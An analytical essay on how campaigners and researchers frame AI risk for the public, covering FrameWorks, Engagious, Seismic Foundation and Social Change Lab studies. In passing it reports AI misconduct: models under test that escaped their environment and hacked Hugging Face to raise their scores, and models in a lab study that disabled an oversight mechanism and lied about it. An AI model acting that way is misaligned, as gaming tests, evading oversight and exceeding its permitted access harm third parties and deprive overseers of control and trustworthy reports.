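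Members of the public thought of Alexa and Fitbit watches more readily than of robots taking over. They attributed AI's mistakes to "glitches", and most liked the idea of AI surveillance that could catch criminals or child abusers. But they doubted that AI could care for anyone. One participant thought that robots looking after children or the sick were as unrealistic as "a dress made of water".

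### Cultural mindsets

The FrameWorks Institute calls the assumptions behind such answers cultural mindsets. These are ways of thinking that people share and rarely notice, whereas an opinion is a view they would state if asked. Its *Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the example of the opinion that people should exercise regularly, which reflects the mindset of individualism, the idea that people's lives result from their own choices. One person can hold several conflicting mindsets, and the framing of a conversation affects which one they draw on.

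The 2026 report describes four mindsets about AI:

- *AI as innovation.* People think technology exists to make life easier, so they assume it is basically good. They overlook the scoring systems that public bodies use to make decisions about them.
- *AI versus humans.* People see AI as humanity's rival, which will take their jobs and make them lazy. They don't notice how many humans it takes to build and run it.
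- *AI as a consumer product.* People think of AI as a luxury that some can afford and others can't. They don't consider that it might harm people who never bought it.
- *Bad actors, not rigged systems.* People think technology is objective, so they blame any harm on whoever misused it. They want to control those individuals and see less need to regulate the industry.

Fear of a takeover belongs to the "AI versus humans" mindset. FrameWorks regards that mindset as unproductive, by which it means that it gets in the way of social change, but a belief that does so could still be true.

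The description of AI as innovation may also be out of date. The people interviewed in 2021 assumed the technology industry meant well, but most adults in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### How FrameWorks tested its messages

About 8,250 people took part in the second phase, nearly all of them in survey experiments.

| Method | Dates | Participants | What they read |
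|---|---|---|---|
| Short one-to-one interviews | December 2022 and August 2024 | 100, in two rounds of 50 | Metaphors in 2022; messages about power and human impact in 2024 |
| Pilot survey | Before the experiments | 250 | One of five definitions of AI |
| Three survey experiments | July 2022 to March 2023 | 7,867 (1,557, 2,931 and 3,379) | One of 32 messages, or nothing |
| Focus groups | 7 to 10 August 2023 | 36, in six groups of six | Definitions, values and real-life examples |

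The methods supplement contradicts itself about whether the focus groups came before or after the experiments. At one point it says the groups helped refine the messages for the experiments, but the experiments had finished five months before the groups met. Elsewhere it says the groups retested messages that had already done well, which fits the dates better. If the pilot came before the first experiment, FrameWorks ran it by July 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT.

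In the pilot, FrameWorks Institute recruited 250 people through the opt-in panel Prolific. Participants first defined AI in their own words and rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness". After some unrelated questions, each read one of five randomly assigned definitions and rated the statements again. The plainest definition described AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". Another also described AI as finding patterns in data, but added that it "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do".

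Afterwards, 21% of the 250 participants said their understanding of AI had changed. FrameWorks judged these two definitions the most effective because people who read them focused more on patterns and less on AI being sentient. The definition that denied consciousness had the highest share of people reporting a change. But only about 50 people reported a change, or roughly ten for each of the five definitions, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

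Participants' ratings also improved on average, whichever definition they read. But everyone in the pilot read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice. A person who has just read that AI isn't conscious can also guess which answer the researchers consider correct.

### Effects in the survey experiments

The survey experiments are stronger evidence than the pilot because they included a control group that read nothing. The company Dynata recruited the respondents from opt-in sources, with quotas for age, sex, race, income, education and party. Each message stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds before the questions began. FrameWorks Institute converted the answers to scores from 0 to 100 and compared the scores for each message with the control group's.

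The published effects are small. Two messages explaining that people are involved at every stage of AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2%. If the control group's average score was 50, the larger effect was about 3 points. Comparing AI to an amplifier reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by 4.0%. Comparing it to an echo of society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% when the message also mentioned who holds power. Without that mention, the effect was 1.75%, too small to distinguish from chance. The largest effect, 7.2%, came from a "garbage in, garbage out" message, which explained that AI trained on biased data gives biased results.

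Some of these effects are probably flukes. FrameWorks compared 32 messages with a control group on at least five sets of questions, or at least 160 comparisons. At the usual threshold, about eight of those would look significant even if no message had any effect, and the supplement doesn't mention correcting for this. The supplement also has no graphs for the definitions alone, though the first experiment tested two, or for support for regulation, though the surveys asked about it.

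None of the survey questions were about whether AI might take over, so all the evidence that a definition calms this fear comes from the interviews and focus groups.

### The reassurance

Some focus group participants began by saying that AI thinks for itself and could take over human societies. After reading that it has no consciousness, they were "seemingly reassured", according to the FrameWorks Institute, and began to treat AI as a technology that people control. Discussion could then move to who designs AI and whom it harms. Examples of software used in policing, health care and child welfare helped focus the discussion further on these questions. Participants saw the potential harm differently in each case, but all agreed that AI shouldn't cause any.

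(The health care example seems to have its logic backwards. It says insurers' software labels patients who have spent little on care as high-risk and therefore denies them extra treatment. Software that judged need by past spending would label them *low*-risk, and they would miss out for that reason.)

FrameWorks is right to qualify its finding with "seemingly." It doesn't report how many people had feared a takeover or how many of them changed their minds. At most 86 people could have read the statement about consciousness, because the metaphors in the 2022 interviews didn't include it. In the 2024 interviews, the statement opened longer messages about corporate power or bias, so the rest of the message may have helped reassure people. In the focus groups, a participant might also have stopped voicing an unusual fear in front of five strangers while still holding it.

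The effect is still plausible, because many people think a conscious machine would be more dangerous. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024 and found that 59% considered AI with subjective experience more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, while 14% disagreed. Most also thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge. Telling such people that AI isn't conscious gives them a reason to think it both less hostile and less capable.

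### Whether fear of a takeover is a misconception

FrameWorks considers it a mistake to see AI as an intelligent being and an existential threat, and says its definition of AI helps to correct this view. Experts disagree about whether AI is an existential threat. Some consider human extinction through loss of control plausible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report concluded in February that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to escape human control.

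Later reviews are similarly cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the research as evidence about component abilities, such as resisting shutdown, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. Most of the studies used artificial settings, and none showed convincingly that its results would carry over to the real world. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, so they had no obvious motive to play the evidence down.

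None of this makes a takeover likely, but it is enough that the fear of one shouldn't be dismissed as a misunderstanding. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. Only 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. About half expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. These percentages are rough, because only one in ten of those invited replied and Field deliberately included some safety researchers. Still, when FrameWorks teaches people that AI is a tool under human control, it takes one side of a dispute among experts.

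### Whether an unconscious machine can be dangerous

Whether AI could escape human control depends on what it can do, not on whether it is aware. A virus has no awareness and can kill millions of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the relevant abilities, including deception and evading oversight, by observable behaviour, without making assumptions about consciousness. In one laboratory study, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. They needn't have felt anything to do this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about a "completely unconscious system" that can tell when people are monitoring it and changes its behaviour accordingly.

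One argument that consciousness does matter is that an AI which believed itself conscious might conclude that its own welfare outweighed everyone else's and that killing all humans was morally right. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) therefore proposes building AI that is provably not conscious, which would remove this motive. But according to the paper, alignment and safety problems would remain, and people could still use such AI in extremely dangerous ways.

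Nobody has proof that today's AI systems lack consciousness. According to *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), the evidence against consciousness in language models is "not decisive". FrameWorks' sentence denies only that AI has consciousness "like humans do", and few experts would object to that. But participants heard it and concluded that AI couldn't take over, which doesn't follow.

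### A definition from before AI agents

Since FrameWorks collected its last data in August 2024, AI agents have become much more common. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* notes that agents use tools such as web browsers and carry out tasks independently, and that people have less control over what they do. Someone whose agent has booked the wrong flight may not be satisfied with a definition of AI as a process for finding patterns in data, which describes part of how the agent works but not what it can do.

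The experts in the 2021 phase had suggested defining AI more broadly, as "computer systems that can perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". That definition would cover agents, and it is less reassuring. FrameWorks left it out of the pilot, where all five definitions were about processing data. Conklin and colleagues had also advised communicators who mean predictive algorithms to say so. A definition that followed this advice would have been much less contentious, because few people fear a takeover by the software used to draw up police rotas.

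FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners published in August, changes the definition slightly by adding that AI uses the patterns it finds "to make predictions or support decisions". This is closer to how police forces and insurers use AI, but the exact wording isn't listed in the methods supplement, so the earlier results may not apply to it. The definition still doesn't describe an agent that makes a decision and acts on it.

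The toolkit makes stronger claims than the research behind it. It says that distinguishing AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear", dropping the earlier "seemingly". It also says that AI lacks judgement, a stronger claim than the ones FrameWorks tested. It warns against a storyline called "techno-dystopia", in which AI is an autonomous force that threatens "humanity, jobs, and social life". This groups fear of extinction with fear of job loss, though a worker could worry about losing their job without believing that AI is autonomous.

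### May a campaign rest on a contested claim?

The FrameWorks Institute acknowledges that the definition leaves out technical detail and, on its own, doesn't seem to teach people that AI can be biased. Stressing that AI lacks human awareness might even make it seem free of human error, so the institute advises campaigners to explain in the same message how people and biased data shape AI's results.

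There is also a good case for its approach. Biased software can harm people now, and someone who thinks of AI as an unstoppable force may see no point in supporting rules for it. Some critics also suspect the motives behind the more frightening warnings. Emily Bender of the University of Washington told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. She said they drew attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. (Whether talk of extinction really distracts people from present harms is something experiments can test.)

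A campaign about biased policing doesn't have to cover every risk of AI, but it shouldn't tell people that the risks it leaves out aren't real. FrameWorks comes close to doing this when it treats fear of a takeover as an error and counts its disappearance as better understanding.

Campaigners may not need to discuss consciousness or takeovers, since the "garbage in, garbage out" message had the largest published effect without mentioning either. They could also keep the point that people decide what AI to build and how to use it. People who fear a takeover would probably agree, since they want people to decide against building the most dangerous systems.

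## Focus groups in which a real incident made catastrophe believable

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious looked for a message that would change the minds of focus group participants who found an AI catastrophe too far-fetched to worry about. This was the opposite of FrameWorks's problem. Warnings from the heads of AI companies did little to convince conservatives. According to Engagious, a true story about AI models that escaped from a test and hacked another company worked much better.

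### The script

Engagious, which tests messages for paying clients, has run its dial tests online since 2020, so people from different regions can join the same group. The first round on AI risk took place on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. Both rounds included conservative and liberal men and women.

The firm began with a hypothesis about the order of the argument. A speaker who opens with extinction may lose the audience at once, so the script started with things people already worry about. Listeners who had just agreed with the speaker about jobs and children would then be readier to believe the same speaker about catastrophe, and after that to accept new rules. The version that Engagious recommends after both rounds has four parts:

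1. *Current problems.* AI threatens jobs and privacy, harms children, dehumanises people and needs data centres.
2. *Emerging problems.* An AI model has already escaped its test environment, hacked others and deceived people.
3. *Future problems.* People could use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI could threaten humans by itself.
4. *Government action.* AI companies aren't taking safety seriously, so the country needs six specific rules.

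Under those rules, the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks. Companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch" for crises. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

Engagious hadn't planned on needing a real example. It added one because the first round had gone badly with conservatives.

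### Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei

In round 1, the script told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned of it. The argument was that people who sell a product have an incentive to call it safe, so their warning should carry more weight than an activist's. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

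Distrust of the three men is the obvious explanation. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. In the spring, only 5% had said that the people leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% said they did not, up from 37% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 young adults who loathed nine leading technology executives.

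But Republicans trust AI companies more than Democrats do, so distrust doesn't explain why conservatives were harder to convince than liberals. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and Axios (2026) reports that the gap has since grown to 12 points. Gallup (2026) also found that Republicans were the political group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, though their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year.

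Perhaps trust in OpenAI makes Altman's warning less alarming. People who think the company is responsible may assume he has the danger under control, while people who think it is reckless may take the warning as an admission of guilt. Some participants may also have known little about Altman. In a poll published by Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, 44% had no opinion of him, compared with 18% for Mark Zuckerberg.

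A simpler explanation is that the liberals arrived more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published around the start of September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Even a weak argument can convince people who already mostly agree with it. To separate these explanations, Engagious would have had to test the same warning from other speakers, such as a retired general or a scientist who doesn't run a company, and it doesn't report trying this.

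In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in August, Amodei attributes the public's negative view of AI to a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies and governments, and says that warnings from AI leaders aren't the main cause. If he is right, executives are poor messengers for any claim about AI, whether alarming or reassuring. Their actions may count for more. After the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing certain military uses of its AI, supporters of both parties praised the refusal in Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026).

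### Support for the rules without fear of catastrophe

People in round 1 supported all six rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Engagious calls this an important finding, but it seems less surprising given that people may support some of the rules for other reasons. They may want a say over a nearby data centre because of their electricity bills, or want to keep advanced chips from China because of the Chinese army.

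Polls taken before the summer's events had similar results. In June, 86% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted a guaranteed off switch. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, which ended on 19 July, 68% of adults and 58% of Republicans said there was too little regulation of AI.

A client who only wanted support for these six rules could therefore have stopped after round 1. Fear of catastrophe might still help a campaign, because frightened people may care more about the rules or accept stricter ones, such as a pause in development. But Engagious doesn't report how much participants cared or what they would do.

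### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain material that would raise their test scores. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. Observers told him it was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

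For round 2, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of this incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed realistic, and Engagious describes the persuasive effect as "sizable".

The main facts of the incident were public before round 1, although Engagious says its full extent came to light between the two rounds. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, a week before round 1 began. This timing helps the firm's case. If most people still hadn't heard the story in mid-August, news coverage can't have done much to change their minds between the rounds, which makes the new script a likelier cause.

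The story might persuade people who had shrugged off the executives' predictions, because they could believe that a break-in happened without trusting Altman's judgement about the future. The admission also embarrassed the company that made it, which might have made it more credible.

By stealing test answers, the models showed that they can do damage their makers didn't intend, and over a whole weekend, but this is far from showing that they could or would disempower humanity. A sceptic could reasonably treat the whole affair as one company's carelessness. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that test environments like this one are notoriously insecure and that OpenAI's wasn't truly sealed. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI had also switched off the model's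 guardrails for the test.

Others thought the public was too complacent. The following week, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. (Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.) Both readings support some regulation, since careless companies need rules too, but only the more alarmed one makes an AI takeover more believable. Engagious doesn't report whether anyone presented the sceptical reading to its participants.

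### Films as a reference point

After hearing about Hugging Face, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, episodes of *Star Trek*, and *Maximum Overdrive*, a 1986 film in which lorries and other machines turn on people. Engagious suspects that its script encouraged this, because the second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood.

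Campaigners often worry that such comparisons make the danger sound silly. Engagious raised this objection before the audience could, then answered it with a real event. Willison had done the same in a title on 22 July, before either round.

The films may leave people with the wrong picture, though. The machines in *The Terminator* want to exterminate humanity, while OpenAI's models acted to get a better score. FrameWorks' definition, which rules out humanlike consciousness, could easily reassure someone who now believes in AI risk because it resembles *The Terminator*. The Hugging Face story doesn't require a conscious or hostile machine, and a campaigner who wants the belief to last would probably do well to say so.

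### "Dumber" and "dehumanizing"

The first script said that AI was making people dumber. Participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, so the message did poorly, except when it was about children. The second script said that AI was "dehumanizing", and it scored much better, especially with liberals.

The first line failed even though the erosion of human abilities and connections was the most common reason people gave Pew for rating AI's risks high. Both results make sense if people think AI weakens other people's minds but not their own. A listener can accept a forecast about society and still resent the same claim when it seems to include them.

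The word "dehumanizing" doesn't insult anyone in the room. It is also vague enough to cover a chatbot that replaces a friend, a phone line with no human at the other end, and software that rejects job applications, so listeners can think of whichever example bothers them. The last example resonates with many people. In an August Rutgers University survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants.

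### Regulation and China

Conservatives accepted government regulation only grudgingly, even after hearing about present problems and future risks. They preferred specific rules to the general idea of "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Liberals accepted the specific rules too, but some expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

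The advice to name specific rules is sensible, since a kill switch is easier to picture than a regulatory regime. But more regulation isn't as unpopular on the right as these sessions might suggest. The 58% of Republicans in Annenberg's survey who said there is too little regulation were answering a general question that didn't mention a kill switch. However, Republicans and conservatives aren't quite the same group, and people who say there is too little regulation may not support paying for an agency.

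Conservatives were also more worried than liberals that China would get chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that rules would bind the United States but not China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump gives a similar reason for opposing a slowdown. Most of the men who raised this fear supported a binding international agreement, so they objected to restraint by one side. But in a group this size, "most of these males" could mean three people.

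The fear also seems to matter less to the wider public. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, slightly under half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, while far more wanted it to keep AI under human control.

### The optimistic script

Engagious also tested a case in favour of AI, and participants found it weak. They didn't believe AI would bring exponential improvements in health, food production and the economy. They doubted it would solve its own energy problem and rejected the idea of an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

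National polls suggest that people object more to the size of these promises than to the hope behind them. In September, CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that people surveyed in early October hoped AI would drive medical innovation and stop cyberattacks. In the passage Willison quoted, Amodei said that promising a cure for cancer had become a cliché and that most people think it deceptive.

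Engagious calls the optimistic case the "opposition" script, which suggests that its client, whom it hasn't named publicly, favours regulation. A firm working for one side may not write the strongest case for the other, and an AI company with the same dials and a month to revise might have written a much stronger script.

### Testing the causal claim

Engagious says the Hugging Face story made catastrophic risk plausible. The story may well have done so, but several things changed between the rounds.

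| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 28 and 29 July | 13 and 20 August |
| Reason to fear a catastrophe | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Science fiction | No open acknowledgement | Script admits the resemblance |
| Harm to people's minds | AI makes people dumber | AI is dehumanising |

Taking out the executives might have helped by itself if conservatives found them irritating. Admitting that the danger sounds like a film might have won over people who were about to raise that objection. The writers had also spent two weeks fixing whatever participants disliked, which usually improves a draft.

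Chance might also explain the difference between the rounds. Engagious doesn't publish participant numbers or dial scores, and it doesn't report assigning people to scripts at random. Even if each round had included 30 conservatives drawn at random, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.96 × √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 25 percentage points.

A proper test would randomise three parts of the script separately:

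- the evidence for catastrophe (the executives' warnings, the incident, both or neither)
- the admission that it sounds like science fiction (included or left out)
- the order (current problems first or catastrophe first).

The third comparison matters because Engagious apparently never tried another order, so its original hypothesis remains untested.

These choices make 16 versions, but the test needn't be enormous. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two kinds of evidence, the number of people each kind needs is

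n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 392

About 1,600 people would therefore be enough to compare all four kinds of evidence. The same sample would also be enough for the other two comparisons, each of which splits it in half. Testing whether the incident works 10 points better on conservatives than on liberals means comparing two differences, so it would take about 780 people of each ideology for each kind of evidence, or more than 6,000 in total.

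It would also help to tell some people the same story with human hackers as the culprits. If those people became just as worried about AI, the original participants were probably reacting to a frightening story about hacking. The researchers should also ask everyone again a week later, because the initial horror may fade.

### Polls before and after the incident

If the incident made catastrophe believable to the country as a whole, polls should show some of the change. In YouGov's polls, the most direct check, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and the late summer of 2026. Among conservatives, whom Engagious had found newly persuadable, it went from 45% to 44%. Conservative concern could have dipped and recovered between the two polls, but more likely most conservatives, like most people in the focus groups, had never heard the story.

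General attitudes hardly moved either. In September, Quinnipiac found about as many people expecting AI to do more harm than good as it had in March. But Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported rising alarm on 22 September, and a poll covered in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) came out the week before.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't explain all of that alarm. By mid-September the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so the public was hearing warnings from the messengers Engagious had dropped. The mood also seems to have softened quickly. Navigator Research found that 42% viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, compared with 46% and 45% at the start of October.

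The incident did not make AI a leading issue either. In a poll two months later, 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety law, so whoever commissioned it had no reason to want that result.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center is best placed to settle the matter, because it interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer and finished two days before OpenAI's admission. If it interviewed them again, asking what they had heard about Hugging Face and repeating its earlier questions, it could compare how much opinion changed among those who knew the story and those who didn't. People who follow the news differ from people who don't, but their earlier answers would show how far apart the two groups already were.

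## Tests that set extinction against jobs, children and other harms

Engagious put jobs and children at the start of its script and catastrophe near the end, but it measured how people felt about the script, not what they would do afterwards. Two other studies tested which harms move people to act. One asked Americans to choose between short messages, and the other had British adults read about a harm and then offered them a real petition. Extinction came last overall in both. Some campaigners now advise opening with everyday harms.

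### Eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to engage with AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The respondents came from five online panels, and the researchers weighted the answers by sex, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

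The scoring method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw 15 screens, each with four of the 18 messages chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling of the four. On average a respondent therefore saw each message three or four times, and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times. A simple way to turn the choices into a score is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

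A message that people chose as the best 1,200 times and as the worst 500 times would score 700/3,500, or 0.2. The score would be zero if people chose the message equally often as best and worst.

MaxDiff stops respondents from calling everything very important, but it only ranks the messages against one another. One theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages had made people eager to sign a petition or none had moved anybody. The test had no control group, and respondents only had to choose among messages.

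An average score can also hide a committed minority. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 choose an extinction message as the best every time they see it, and the other 950 choose it as the worst half the time. The message would score 0.05 − 0.475, or −0.425, and probably rank last. Yet 50 committed people can start a campaign, which may be more than a message with mild appeal to everyone would lead anyone to do.

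### Jobs first, extinction last

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score overall.

The paper's abstract says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in its results the theme came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly says that existential risk is last on the public's list of AI concerns in every demographic group, citing a Seismic poll. If that poll is the message test, the claim is wrong about the groups and about the question, since respondents were judging messages rather than saying what concerned them.

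The title's contrast between "catastrophic" and "concrete" doesn't fit the results very well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, scored higher than messages about inequality and mental health, which are everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worry about global security raised the weapons score. They blame the poor result for mental health on a single message, about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real, and say that the theme averages zero without it. That may be right, but removing the worst message would raise the average of any theme, including existential risk. With only three messages per theme, it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects the theme or the way its messages were written.

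The result for children looks more reliable, because all three messages about them did about equally well. They appealed especially to women and people over 65, but also to people without children, among whom the theme ranked second. In focus groups, participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots.

The win for jobs is more doubtful. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could sincerely pick the jobs message as the most compelling every time, yet respond by retraining and never write to a politician.

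### Three explanations that the test didn't test

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fall flat.

One possible explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their existing view of the world, so they dismiss the message that reminded them. The researchers think "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, may catch people's attention and then set off this defence.

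Another is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's abilities doubled every month, they would be 4,096 times as great after a year. Someone who expected the first month's gain to repeat each month would predict only a thirteenfold rise. Many warnings about superintelligence depend on AI improving itself faster and faster, which will seem absurd to someone who expects steady progress.

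The last reason is that extinction has no link to most people's lives. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. A parent can easily imagine losing a child, but people have no experience of an AI takeover to draw on.

All three explanations come from research on other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care, and the researchers call their application to AI "inferential". The message test measured which messages people preferred and couldn't show why. Its results count somewhat against the first explanation, that people avoid thoughts of death. Weapons of mass destruction and stories about teenage suicide also remind people of death, yet both themes did better than extinction. If that avoidance were the main problem, they should have done poorly too.

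Disbelief is a simpler explanation, and the paper cites surveys in which both experts and the public think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. The difference matters to campaigners because people who think the message is false need better evidence, which won't help much with people who reject it out of fear. The paper came out eight months before the Hugging Face break-in, when there was far less evidence to offer.

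Trippenbach and colleagues discuss one awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and changed opinion. They argue that viewers could relate the film to the bombed cities of the Second World War. This implies that an extinction warning can work once something comparable has happened on a smaller scale.

The paper's other evidence is Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement on extinction, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when stories about AI and suicide were in the news. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile. People who fear extinction also have no particular reason to search for that phrase.

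### Two audiences from a five-country survey

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, partly to find out who would be easiest to mobilise. Each respondent answered 15 questions by choosing a position between two opposed statements. The analysts used principal component analysis, which combines answers that tend to vary together into a single score. For example, if people who expect AI to destroy jobs also tend to expect it to increase inequality, the method can replace the two answers with one score for economic pessimism. The first three scores captured 49% of the variation in the answers.

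A clustering program then sorted people into groups. It treated the population as a mixture of overlapping clouds of points, estimated each person's probability of belonging to each cloud, and put them in the likeliest one. Adding more groups always makes such a model fit better, so the analysts used a measure that penalises complexity:

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

L is the probability of the observed answers under the model, k is the number of estimated values in the model, and n is the number of respondents. A lower result means a better balance between fit and simplicity. The analysts chose 20 groups, identified five that combined worry about AI with a habit of civic action, and recommended two of these most strongly.

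*Tech-Positive Urbanites*, about 20 million people across the five countries, are educated, follow the news and protest more often than most. They use AI avidly and would trust it with their finances, but are twice as likely as the average respondent to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. *World Guardians*, about 31 million people, are somewhat older, richer and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry about climate change, and 60% say there isn't enough AI regulation.

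The advice to lead with everyday harms suits the first group much better than the second. World Guardians feel their own jobs are fairly safe. They worry about future generations and about AI making decisions in war (57%) and politics (54%), so a message about a danger to all of society might appeal to them more than one about employment. The message test doesn't show whether this is true, because it was a separate survey and the paper breaks down its results by characteristics such as age, sex and vote, not by these groups.

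### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, proposed a set of experiments in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal posted on Manifund. The experiments have eight conditions, covering harms such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and extinction. To measure action more directly, the lab planned to record whether people signed a petition or joined a campaign group, as well as what they intended to do. The lab warns that messages that work in an experiment may fail in the real world.

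The lab ran its trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults and preregistered it, recording its plan in advance so that it couldn't switch to whichever outcome looked best. People read about a harm, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who favours emphasising everyday harms, reports scores from the trial on an index that runs up to 100: environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

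The top harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index expresses each result relative to the best one. If so, the scores show the order of the harms but not the size of the differences, and a score of 14 almost certainly doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. For example, if reading about the environment raised the share of people who signed a petition by 7 percentage points and reading about extinction raised it by 1 point, the scores would be 100 and 14. Effects of 0.7 and 0.1 points would produce the same scores, but the difference between them would be too small to matter to a campaign.

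The essay gives no margins of error, but the sample size allows a rough estimate. If the lab kept its eight conditions and made them equal in size, each had about 433 people. With a quarter of people signing, the margin on the difference between two conditions would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75/433), or about 6 points. The trial could then barely detect the larger of those two imaginary gaps and could not detect the smaller one. An index that combines answers to several questions would be more precise than a single yes-or-no question, so the finding that extinction ranks well below the environment may be reliable even if the order in the middle is not.

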